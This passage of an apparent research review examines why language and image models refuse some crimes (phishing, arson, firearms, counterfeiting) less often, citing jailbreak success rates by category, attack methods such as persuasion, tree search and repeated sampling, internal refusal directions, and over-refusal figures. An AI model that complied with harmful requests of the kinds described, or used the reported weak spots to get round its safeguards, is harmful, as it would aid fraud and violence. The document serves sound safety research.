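GPT-5.2 had the highest safe rate on every set except SIUO, where Qwen3-VL did slightly better. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest rates on the first four sets, and Doubao 1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the lowest rates on the three sets of attacks.

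SIUO comes closest to the question about repairing "this", because the model has to combine an innocent picture with innocent words. All five models did well on it, though it might be expected to be among the hardest sets. The judge may partly explain this result. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, which processes only text, so it could rate a repair guide as harmless when the guide is dangerous only because the photo shows a rifle. SIUO also has only 167 prompts, compared with several thousand in the largest sets.

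Comparing these rates with text-only results is also risky. Under attack, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses 97% of the time with images and 54% of the time with text alone, but the tests used different attacks, so the gap doesn't show that images made the model safer. The text test applied 30 kinds of attack to each of 100 harmful requests, and some of the attacks adapted to the model's replies. The image test used fixed collections of prompts because creating adaptive image attacks would have taken too long.

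The results for images with text are not broken down by harm category, but two of the published failures are close to phishing and counterfeiting. In one, GPT-5.2 was given a picture of an email and asked for a descriptive analysis, and it listed the psychological tactics and practical elements of a phishing attack. Ma and colleagues count this as unsafe, but a fraud-awareness course explains much the same things.

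In the other, clearer failure, Qwen3-VL drafted a fake internal contract that implied illicit foreign funding, with plausible names and legal wording. It answered in text, which is enough because a forged contract persuades mainly through its words. Both examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

### When the model produces the image

Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety for image generators, because a model can also respond safely by producing a harmless image. Ma and colleagues sent 315 openly harmful prompts to Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. The two generators refused about equally often, averaging roughly 21%, but Nano Banana Pro either refused or produced a harmless image for 60% of the prompts, compared with 48% for Seedream.

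In the worst cases, more than 76% of images were unsafe in the disturbing content category and more than 69% in the violence category. Results were much better for intellectual property, with a safe rate of up to 75%. Illegal activities were a separate category, and Nano Banana Pro sometimes drew them in a cartoon style instead of refusing. A cartoon of a burglary doesn't teach anyone to break into a house, but the judge looked for harmful content in the picture, not whether the picture would help someone commit a crime.

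Attacks exposed a clear gap in one generator. Ma and colleagues used 100 published attack prompts in each of three categories and recorded how often the generators produced a harmful image:

| Category | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 25% | 19% |
| Hate | 33% | 84% |

Seedream was better than Nano Banana Pro on nudity, slightly better on violence and far worse on hate. Both generators received the same prompts, so the gap on hate isn't due to Seedream getting harder ones. As with text, different models may be weak in different categories.

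A further test drew its prompts from China's rules for generative AI. Both generators shared two main weaknesses, privacy and intellectual property, although intellectual property had been among the safest categories in the first test. The reversal is probably due to the prompts, which implied the violation, whereas those in the first test openly requested harmful images. A generator can refuse a request that names a protected character and still draw the same character from a description.

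Neither test has a main category for counterfeit money or forged documents, and neither gives a rate for them. The closest category for fake branded goods is intellectual property, which also covers copied artwork and film characters. Its conflicting results therefore give little idea of how often a generator would help with a fake handbag label.

Counterfeits are also difficult for a filter that inspects images. Blood and nudity are visible in the picture, but a good image of a banknote looks much the same whether it is for a school lesson or a forger. Ma and colleagues found that generators were weakest where the violation depended on intent, context or law, and with forged documents it often depends on all three. Banknotes should be easier to detect than documents in one respect, because a filter has a limited number of designs to recognise, whereas an invented employment letter has no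 original to match.

A test of generated banknotes would therefore need a different standard from the one for violent images. The judge would have to decide whether the picture could pass as money once printed. A generator that draws an obviously fictional banknote when asked for one has reduced the risk without refusing, so counting only refusals would miss the safest useful answer.

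## Why some categories are refused less often

The tests described so far show only a few clear gaps, such as fraud for Gemma-4-31B and phishing and ransomware for Claude Opus 4.8. For firearms, arson and counterfeiting there is no rate at all, so nobody yet knows whether there is a gap to explain. But if a model does refuse one crime less often than another, there are five likely reasons:

- Dual use: harmful and ordinary requests read alike, so the wording doesn't reveal the intent.
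- Thin training data: the model learned from few refusals of that crime.
- Priority: the developer put its strongest safeguards elsewhere, on harms such as mass-casualty weapons and child abuse.
- Merged classes: the crime is a small part of a broad class with an acceptable average.
- The tests themselves: prompt sets repeat some crimes, which then fill any list of failures.

Dual use, limited data and priority affect how models behave. Merged classes and repetitive tests mainly affect what testers see, so they can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

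### When harmful and ordinary requests read alike

If a thief and a security trainer ask for the same phishing email in the same words, a model that judges intent has to answer both or refuse both. If dual use explains the lower refusal rates, compliance should therefore drop once users state a harmful aim. Over-refusal should also be more common in these categories, because the model will sometimes refuse the trainer.

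Gemma's results fit the prediction about stated aims, since the model answered 52.6% of requests that only implied a harmful aim and 1.9% of those that stated it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to arson and explosives in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse, for the electrical details of igniting a firework composition remotely. It answered in full, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly blunter words.

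Neither version mentioned a victim or a target, so the user's stated intent hardly changed. The example shows that a small change in wording can make a model refuse, but it is a single pair, chosen to illustrate the point.

A controlled comparison in the same paper is better evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The first learned to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of the request, and the second learned to keep its own answer safe. The second gave safer responses to dual-use prompts, while the two did about equally well on harmless and openly malicious ones. We would expect this result if unclear intent had caused many of the failures. Most of the dual-use prompts fell under "illicit wrongdoing", the class most likely to contain all four categories in this report.

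A test of the prediction about over-refusal needs harmless requests on the same subjects. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran such a test on a small guard model they trained on Russian and English text. For each topic, they used 110 harmful requests in Russian and 110 harmless ones. The table shows nine of the 16 topics they report, with the number of harmful training examples labelled with each topic.

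| Topic | Labelled training examples | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,916 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Military conflict | none | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Copyright | none | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Cybercrime | 7,621 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Nazi propaganda | 31 | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| Extremism | none | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Non-violent and financial crime | 3,417 | 7.3% | 2.7% |
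| Drugs | 1,805 | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Offensive language | 6,981 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Counting both kinds of error, the guard did worst on weapons, military conflict, copyright and cybercrime, where harmful and harmless requests share much of their vocabulary. It made almost no errors on offensive language, where the harm is in the words themselves.

But the weapons result also shows a weakness in the dual-use explanation. The guard missed only two of the 110 harmful weapons requests, and it flagged 27 of the 110 harmless ones. When harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart, a model will make errors, but it can refuse too much as easily as too little. Dual use therefore explains why a category is difficult but not why a model answers ambiguous requests instead of refusing them.

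### Few training examples

Models learn to refuse from examples, so they may refuse requests about a crime less often if their training included few examples of it. This explains a gap only if refusals learned for one crime carry over poorly to another. Otherwise, a model trained heavily to refuse hate speech might also refuse arson requests without ever having seen one. If the explanation is right, models should miss more harmful requests where examples are scarce, and adding examples of the neglected crime should help more than adding the same number about something else.

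The training data for HiveTraceGuard-Pro are uneven, with 1,916 labelled examples on weapons, 6,981 on offensive language and 31 on Nazi propaganda. Weapons would look neglected from these counts alone.

The error rates don't suggest that the guard misses more harmful requests on topics with fewer labelled examples. Cybercrime had four times as many examples as weapons but six times as many missed requests. The 95% intervals for the error rates, about 0.5% to 6% for weapons and 6% to 18% for cybercrime, barely touch. The guard also caught all 110 harmful requests about extremism, for which it had no labelled examples. Across the 13 topics with both a training count and a test result, the rank correlation between the number of examples and missed requests is close to zero.

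There are several reasons not to rule out thin data on this evidence:

- Only 18.2% of the 192,464 harmful training examples carry one of the 14 reported topic labels. The rest could include thousands of examples about weapons.
- Oblakov and colleagues wrote the test themselves and used it while developing the guard, so its error rates may be lower than they would be on unfamiliar requests.
- A guard only has to classify a request. A chat model also has to balance refusing against being helpful, and may need more examples to do that well.

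The corpus seems to have enough examples of phishing, which the guard's written policy names under cybercrime, the largest labelled topic. Neither arson nor counterfeiting has its own label. The closest entries are property crime and, under financial crime, fraud, but the counts don't show whether either includes any examples about deliberate fires or fake banknotes.

A public set of refusal examples shows how chat-model training could neglect some crimes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful and had a language model turn each into a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a request. The harms they list in these requests include harassment, malware, hacking, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. The list doesn't name weapons, arson or counterfeiting, although physical harm and fraud could cover them.

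In a set built this way, the number of refusals for a crime depends on how often harmful web pages discuss it. People write a great deal of abuse online and probably much less about forging watermarks. A developer who wanted equal coverage would have to add examples of the missing crimes.

More than half of the roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts that Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI used concern illicit wrongdoing, which seems to contradict the idea that crime gets little attention in safety data. They drew these prompts from ChatGPT traffic and used them to evaluate models, so the share doesn't directly measure the training mix, but it does suggest that a large developer has plenty of illicit requests to learn from. However, "illicit" includes biological and cyber risks as well as ordinary crime, so the more than 4,500 illicit prompts could still include only a handful about counterfeiting.

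### Recognising harm and refusing it

Whether refusals carry over from one crime to another depends partly on how a model computes them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

As a model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each word or marker. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages:

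harmfulness direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

Researchers measured one direction at the end of the user's request. They calculated a second, the refusal direction, in the same way from requests the model refused and requests it accepted, but measured it slightly later, after the markers that close the user's turn. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make a model refuse them.

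To tell the two directions apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, where the right answer is no, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. The models therefore seem to represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

The harmfulness directions also differed more between risk categories than the refusal directions did. This may mean that a model detects harm in several ways, which feed into a largely shared refusal mechanism. Training a model to refuse hate speech could then help it refuse arson requests, as long as it already detects that arson is harmful. If so, having few arson refusals in the training data would matter less than it first appears.

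A gap could then arise because the model fails to recognise a harmful request, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues used the internal harmfulness signal to classify harmful requests that each model had accepted, which gives a rough way to separate the two. The signal classified 94% of these requests as harmful in Llama 2, 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama 2 therefore recognised the harm in almost all the harmful requests it accepted, while the other two models seem to have missed it in over 40% of theirs.

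Dual use would mostly cause models to miss that a request is harmful. Low priority could lead a model to comply with requests it recognises as harmful, if its developer gave it little reason to refuse them. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. Training can evidently change which requests a model refuses with little effect on whether it recognises them as harmful.

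Attacks also work at both stages. Persuasion sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless, while other attacks mainly weakened the refusal signal. A persuasive cover story may therefore lead a model to treat an openly harmful request much like a dual-use one. This could be why persuasion worked so well against Fable 5.1, but nobody has published measurements of that model's internals.

The harmfulness signal may also partly reflect bluntness. In the Qwen3Guard experiment described earlier, a shift calculated from harmless text of varying bluntness made the guard flag nearly all harmful requests. Harmful requests in public test sets tend to be blunt, so a direction calculated from them could pick up the tone as well as the harm. The results for separate risk categories could have the same problem. They also cover broad categories, not arson or counterfeiting.

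### Strongest safeguards for the worst harms

Developers can't give every harm the same attention, and they worry more about a biological attack than a forged cheque. If these priorities explain the gaps, models should comply least often with requests involving mass-casualty weapons or child abuse, and more often with requests involving everyday crime.

There is good evidence that developers set such priorities. The only case study in the paper by Yuan and colleagues is about biological risk. It uses its own set of 620 prompts and includes a separate analysis of how harmful the unsafe responses were. Of the unsafe responses to those prompts, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's posed moderate or high harm. The paper has no comparable study of fraud. The evidence from published usage policies is more mixed, since Anthropic's treats mass-casualty weapons separately from conventional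 ones but OpenAI's doesn't.

Categories that get more attention don't always have fewer failures. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tree search succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety requests to Opus 4.8, the highest rate of the ten categories. Intellectual property had the lowest, at 3.3%. If safeguards against child abuse were the strongest and worked as intended, child safety should have had one of the lowest rates.

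The child-safety category mixes very different harms. It covers sexual abuse material, grooming and trafficking, but also getting round age checks. Attempts involving age checks succeeded 19.8% of the time across tree search and persuasion combined, nearly twice the 10.8% for child safety as a whole. This milder harm accounts for part of the category's high rate, but it can't account for all of it, because one of the confirmed successes Franco prints concerns isolating a teenager in order to control them.

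Child-safety failures fell between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which favours the explanation that developers prioritise some categories over others. Franco takes the fall as evidence that targeted repairs work. Anthropic may well have concentrated on child safety in Fable 5.1, but the test results can't confirm that it did.

Priority would also explain a gap between refusals for mass-casualty and conventional weapons, if one exists. Researchers would have to test the same model on both with similar prompts to find out. Priority would be a slightly awkward explanation if models were equally weak on arson and counterfeiting, because arson can kill people and models should therefore refuse it more often.

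### How an average hides a weak subclass

The rate for a class is an average of the rates for its subclasses, weighted by the number of attempts in each. If a weak subclass makes up a share *w* of the attempts, then

class rate = w × (rate in the weak subclass) + (1 − w) × (rate in the rest)

A high success rate in a small subclass therefore adds little to the overall rate. For example, 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded across tree search and persuasion combined, but 26.7% of the phishing and ransomware attempts in that category did.

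According to the published counts, there were 725 cybersecurity requests, each attacked once by each method, and 134 successes. The study doesn't report the size of the phishing and ransomware subclass, but the formula can be used to work out what different sizes would imply.

| Phishing and ransomware as a share of cybersecurity | Success rate for the rest |
|---|---|
| 4% (the smallest possible) | 8.5% |
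| 10% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 1.8% |

The subclass's share can't exceed about 35%, because it would then account for more than all 134 successes. Attempts to get help developing software exploits, a second weak subclass, succeeded 21.9% of the time. If all seven cybersecurity subclasses were equally large, the remaining five would have had an average success rate of only about 3.2%. The model could therefore have been strong on most of the category and very weak on two parts of it, even though the category's success rate was only somewhat higher than the overall 5.8%.

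A weakness on arson could be hidden in the same way. Attempts in the physical-safety category succeeded 4.2% of the time against Opus 4.8. Suppose 3% of those attempts concerned arson and succeeded as often as those on phishing and ransomware. They would account for only 0.8 of the 4.2 percentage points, so readers would have no reason to suspect a problem with arson from the category's overall rate.

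A merged class can explain why a weakness goes unnoticed, but something else must cause the model to answer more requests.

Merging categories can cause some of them to be refused less often if developers use the same broad classes in training. In Yuan and colleagues' method, each prompt belongs to a safety category with a written specification of what makes an answer unsafe. They report results for four such categories: illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. If OpenAI tracked only those four, a model could improve on illicit behaviour as a whole while getting worse on counterfeiting. The company may keep more detailed internal records, which would let it find and fix a weak subclass even if its public reports show only averages.

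### Crimes that the test sets repeat

The prompt sets researchers use also affect which failures people notice. The best-documented case is AdvBench, an influential early set of 520 machine-written requests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of these requests, about 5%, ask for bomb-making instructions.

Suppose a model answers 10% of requests about every crime, so that it has no compliance gap. It then has a 92% chance of answering at least one of 24 prompts about bombs, but only a 10% chance of answering the prompt for a crime that has just one. A researcher looking for a striking failure will therefore nearly always find one about a bomb, and readers who see the same example in paper after paper may conclude that models are especially weak on bombs.

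Souly and colleagues counted prompts about bombs. People sometimes make the same complaint about phishing and counterfeit money, and anyone could easily check it by counting those prompts in AdvBench, which is public. Until someone does, the complaint is only a plausible explanation for why these crimes so often appear together.

Near-duplicate prompts also work somewhat like repeated tries at one request, which can raise success rates sharply. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, and none succeeded on a single try by any of their three standards. When they sent each request 100 times at a common randomness setting, half the requests drew at least one response that their stricter judge model classified as harmful. Nobody had checked that judge against human ratings, and some of the 100 responses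 were incoherent. But the result suggests that a model has many more chances to fail on a crime with two dozen similar prompts than on a crime with one.

Some reported failures to refuse didn't produce harmful answers. One study reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and its example looked like the start of a bomb-making answer. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full responses, they found nothing that would help anyone build a bomb. They also found that disguising a request tends to make a model less capable. A judge that counts every non-refusal therefore probably distorts comparisons between crimes, because it gives the same score to a confused, useless answer about explosives and a clumsy phishing email that may still fool someone.

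Other old test sets include questions that models can't answer or needn't refuse. Souly and colleagues found a request for classified nuclear information, which a model presumably doesn't have, and a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places. Like the dating-app prompts, these can create an apparent gap.

Nguyen and colleagues used a version of AdvBench that earlier researchers had cut from 520 requests to 50 to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. This stops requests about bombs from dominating the set, but 50 prompts spread over many crimes are far too few to estimate the refusal rate for any one of them.

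Souly and colleagues instead built a new set, StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts and at least 50 in each of six categories. About a tenth of the prompts still come from AdvBench. The team kept only requests that the leading models of the time refused when asked plainly. That suits testing attacks but makes the set unsuitable for finding compliance gaps. If those models had readily answered plain requests about counterfeiting, the filtering would have removed those requests. This filtering may also partly explain why Gemma answered so few of the direct requests from StrongREJECT.

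Repetition affects the number of failures but not the expected success rate per attempt, so it can't explain the 26.7% rate for phishing and ransomware against Opus 4.8 or Gemma's higher rate on fraud. It may explain why bombs, phishing and fake money have a reputation as shared weak spots, which the measured rates don't clearly support.

### Which explanation fits which category

Dual use and merged classes are the explanations that best fit **phishing**. A phishing email written for security training can be identical to a real one, and the results for Opus 4.8 show how a broad cybersecurity average can hide a weakness on phishing. Thin data is a less convincing explanation, because training policies name phishing and cybercrime, and both are well represented in the one corpus with published counts.

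The near-zero phishing rates for both Fable models seem to count against dual use as an explanation, but the models may also be refusing legitimate requests. A model can avoid nearly all phishing attacks by refusing most requests for realistic emails, including those from security trainers. Franco's test had no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Anthropic solved the problem or replaced harmful answers with unnecessary refusals.

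**Weapons** need more than one explanation. Bombs get much of their attention because they appear repeatedly in the tests. For firearms, dual use seems the most likely cause of errors, because collectors, hunters and criminals ask about the same mechanisms. But the guard-model results suggest that these errors may mainly affect harmless requests. Models could still refuse firearms requests less often than requests about weapons of mass harm if developers give the latter priority, particularly if they build special safeguards only for those weapons.

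The merged-classes explanation applies to arson, but mostly as a reason why there is no figure for it. Dual use applies to questions about fire investigation, but hardly at all to a request for how to burn down a named building. If models answered such requests more often than other violent ones, thin data would be a better explanation.

Thin data is a more plausible explanation for **counterfeiting** than for the other categories, since neither the guard model's topics nor the list of harms in the web-based refusal set mentions it. Dual use also applies to questions about banknote security features, but not to requests for help passing off a copy as genuine, where the intent is plain. Neither explanation has been tested with counterfeiting counted separately.

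### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish between most of these explanations with one new set of requests. The set would cover the four categories and a comparison category such as hate speech, with equal numbers of newly written requests in each, matched for severity. Each request would have two wordings, one that states the harmful aim and one that omits it, and a harmless counterpart on the same subject.

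The explanations predict different results:

- If dual use causes a gap, it should shrink or vanish when the harmful aim is stated. Models should also refuse more of the harmless counterparts in that category.
- If priority causes it, matching for severity should remove most of the gap. Within arson, models should refuse requests about an occupied building more often than requests about a litter bin.
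- If the old prompt sets created the appearance of a gap, it should disappear with new prompts in equal numbers.
- If thin data causes it, the gap should remain even when the aim is clear and the severity is the same.

The set would have to be fairly large. Detecting a gap between rates of 20% and 40% takes about 80 prompts per category. Testing whether that gap disappears when the wording changes takes about twice as many, because it compares two differences instead of two rates. Five categories would then need about 800 harmful requests, each in two wordings, plus the harmless ones. Researchers would also have to report every category separately, or the results would have the same problem as the merged classes.

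A gap that remains after all these checks would be consistent with a shortage of refusal examples in the training data, but wouldn't prove it. To show that, researchers would need to train an open model. They could train one copy on 500 extra refusals of arson requests and another on 500 extra refusals of hate-speech requests, and leave a third unchanged. If only the arson examples reduced compliance with arson requests, a shortage of such examples would be a likely cause. If the hate-speech examples reduced it just as much, the model would need more refusal training in general, rather than more about arson.

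Measurements inside the same model could show why it answers some harmful requests. If those requests register internally as harmful, the model needs training to refuse what it already detects; otherwise, it needs training to detect the crime. The researchers would have to include blunt but harmless requests when they calculate the harmfulness direction, so that they don't mistake bluntness for harm.

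All of this is possible with open models. Outsiders can vary the prompts they give Claude or GPT models but can't inspect the hidden states or training data, so only Anthropic and OpenAI can find out how many examples of arson or counterfeiting their models were trained on.

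## Closing a gap without refusing legitimate requests

A developer could close a compliance gap on phishing by having its model refuse every request that mentions the subject, but the model would then also refuse to help security trainers and people worried about an email they received. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how many harmful answers a remedy prevents and how many harmless requests it causes the model to refuse.

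### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues developed, replaces the choice between complying and refusing. It has two stages.

In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with OpenAI's written policy on the subject, and produces its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. It can respond in three ways:

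- It answers in full if the request is harmless.
- It gives general guidance without working details if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't ban it.
- It refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a reward for each. Two scores between 0 and 1 determine the reward:

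reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that follows the policy gets a safety score of 1, one with a severe or definite violation gets 0, and one with a minor violation gets a score in between. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative.

Suppose someone asks how investigators recognise a deliberate fire. With made-up numbers, a bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a general explanation 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and a guide to leaving no traces 1 × 0 = 0. The general explanation scores highest whether the user is an investigator or an arsonist, so the method suits dual-use requests.

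The formula doesn't set a hard limit, though. An answer with a small violation could score 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and beat the safe explanation. Which answer scores higher depends largely on how heavily the safety score penalises small violations.

OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user wants advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. Intent still counts when it is plain. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give someone else.

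The method probably suits some of the four categories better than others. A model can explain banknote security features without explaining how to copy them, and describe how a rifle works without saying how to convert it. Phishing emails are harder to handle this way because the text itself is the harmful product. The model could write a training version with an invented sender, but a thief could replace the sender with a real bank within seconds.

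### Results for illicit requests

On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses 9 percentage points more often than the refusal-trained o3. That figure covers all subjects, but most of the dual-use prompts concerned illicit activity, and Yuan and colleagues report especially large gains on those. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from safe completion.

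In the controlled pair of models described earlier, illicit dual-use prompts again had some of the larger safety gains. But on openly malicious illicit prompts, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, which would fit a reward that allows small violations in exchange for more help.

They also had outside reviewers compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, including harmless, dual-use and malicious requests. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which response.

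| | Controlled, refusal-trained | Controlled, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The safe-completion models are modestly safer and much more helpful. Their serious failures fell by more than their overall safety scores improved. The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model in the controlled pair, and half as high for GPT-5 as for o3. Reviewers still rated about one in ten responses from each safe-completion model unsafe or borderline unsafe. The results don't report phishing, arson, firearms or counterfeiting separately from other illicit requests.

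### Whether partial answers add up

The obvious objection to safe completion is that a user can assemble a harmful method from several permitted answers. Someone might ask for an overview, then about common mistakes, then about a material, without ever asking for instructions. A partial answer to the first question gives them vocabulary for the next one, whereas a refusal would have stopped them there.

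One reply is that refusal training has the same problem, possibly in a worse form. A refusal-trained model answers each innocent-looking question in full, as o3 did with the firework question. GPT-5 left the electrical details out of its answer to the same question, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered a checklist of questions for a supplier. Several such answers together would still omit the hard-to-find part. The other reply is that general information is mostly public already, so withholding it hinders students more than criminals.

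These replies work best when the danger lies in a few specific details, and less well when each part is ordinary on its own. A phishing campaign, for example, needs a list of names, a polite email and a login page. Yuan and colleagues graded each response separately, so they didn't measure how much a determined user could collect over several messages. Measuring that would require a judge to grade the whole conversation, ideally against a target the tester set in advance. Song and colleagues found a large rise in success with six-message attacks, which is a good reason to run such a test.

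### Do the examples have to be harmful?

Safe completion concerns how developers reward answers, but developers also have to decide which examples a model needs, particularly when requests include images. They usually collect harmful images and requests to pair with refusals, which is slow and unpleasant work. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested whether collecting this data is necessary.

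They started with VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 training examples on privacy, risky behaviour, deception and discrimination. They changed one feature at a time, for example by replacing the harmful images with unrelated ones or the explained refusals with one stock sentence. The fine-tuned models still resisted nearly all the image attacks. The clear exception came after they swapped the images, when 38% of attacks that hide a request in a picture of text succeeded against one of the four models.

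The team then removed all harmful content from the training data. They took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with a stock refusal, and mixed these examples with 5,000 ordinary ones. The table shows the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B. Both kinds of training used the same number of ordinary examples.

| | Original model | VLGuard | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
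| Image attacks that succeeded (MM-SafetyBench) | 96.4% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Harmful text requests refused (XSTest) | 75.5% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Harmless text requests refused (XSTest) | 8.0% | 22.8% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary image requests refused (MMInstruct) | 0.0% | 1.0% | 11.6% |

Refusals made up about 29% of the new training set, so a model that had learned to refuse at random would have refused about 29% of all requests. This model resisted over 94% of the attacks and refused far fewer ordinary requests, so it must already have had some ability to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on images had taught the model to comply with any request that came with a picture, and that the refusals undid this. Their conclusion fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse.

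Curated data still helped with harmful text, where VLGuard produced many more refusals. But it also made the model refuse more than one in five harmless questions that sound harmful. The stock refusals led the model to refuse some ordinary requests to describe an image. Many of the medical questions had also asked for image descriptions.

The amount of refusal data also matters. When refusals equal to 5% of the data were added during the model's original image training, about 60% of MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded, as did nearly all the attacks that used pictures of text. In earlier experiments, 5% was enough for text, but those refusals were attached to harmful prompts.

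These results suggest trying a general increase in refusal training before collecting thousands of new examples to close a gap on arson or counterfeiting. They don't show that this would work. The models are small and old by current standards, the results aren't broken down by crime, and the test counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

### Matching the form of the answer

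Some multimodal models can answer by marking a point or a box on an image, which a robot or another program can then act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when they answer this way. On VLSU, a set of directly harmful requests, five models refused an average of 63% of requests when asked for text and 19% when asked to point.

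The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. They also trained versions without some of this data, and tried a safety instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with no training. The last column shows refusals on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with images that look risky.

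| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmful requests refused, pointing | Harmful requests refused, text | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Full training mixture | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |
| Safety examples in text form only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Safety examples in pointing form only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| No harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 99.8% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
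| Original with a safety instruction | 31.0% | 91.2% | 27.7% |

Training on the full mixture worked in nearly every harm category. Before training, the model refused 0% to 33% of pointing requests in each of VLSU's 15 categories; afterwards it refused 94% to 100%. For text answers, the refusal rate in one category rose only from 52% to 76%. The percentages imply just 21 requests in that category, so the 95% interval for the final rate runs from about 55% to 89%. The published table identifies the categories only by code, so it's unclear whether this one involves weapons or fraud.

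The training also increased refusals of harmless requests by about nine points. Without the harmless examples on sensitive subjects, the model refused almost everything. A developer who adds refusals of phishing requests to the training data should therefore also add harmless phishing questions with helpful answers. The developer should also test on harmless requests from a different source. The model trained on the full mixture refused at most 4% of harmless requests similar to its training data, so testing only on those would have hidden most of the increase.

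For text answers, the safety instruction worked nearly as well as the training, with a similar increase in refusals of harmless requests. It was much less effective for pointing, and on VisionReasoner-7B, the other model tested, it was also much less effective than training for text. Still, an instruction takes minutes to write and is easy to withdraw, so it makes sense to try one first.

Shayegani and colleagues also found some evidence that refusals carry over from one harm to another. They trained one version on harmless examples and only 50 refusals, all of them about social stereotypes. It refused 78.5% of directly harmful pointing requests, up from 9.7%, compared with 96.5% for the version trained on the full mixture. Training on an unrelated harm can therefore close much of a gap, but examples of the harm itself seem to help further.

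The transfer was uneven on a third set, which concerned robot safety and was not used in training. After the full training, the model refused 97% of pointing requests that would harm people but only 64% of those that would damage property. Arson usually damages property, so this may be a weak sign that the training would transfer less well to arson, though dropping an object off a conveyor belt is very different from burning down a warehouse.

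### Guard models with finer labels

A developer can update a guard model without retraining the chat model. Most guards divide requests into safe and unsafe, with no category for dual-use requests. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained guards to use five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe.

Three existing guards classified each request or response as safe or unsafe, and their combined verdicts determined its level. Examples went into the lowest level if all three verdicts were "safe" and the highest if all three were "unsafe". Those with mixed verdicts went into the levels between, according to how often examples with the same verdicts were unsafe in two labelled datasets. For requests, the unsafe shares from the lowest level to the highest were 3%, 21%, 56%, 85% and 97%.

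A developer could let the chat model answer requests at the lowest level normally, ask it for a safe completion at the middle levels and block requests at the highest. The percentages wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic, though, because harmful requests are much rarer there than in a safety dataset. Most requests at the middle levels would therefore probably be harmless.

Guards trained with five levels had an average F1 score of 78 to 79 across 11 tests, compared with about 68 for guards trained with two. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls when a guard misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. Also teaching the guards the order of the levels raised the score to between 80 and 81. The size of the guard made little difference.

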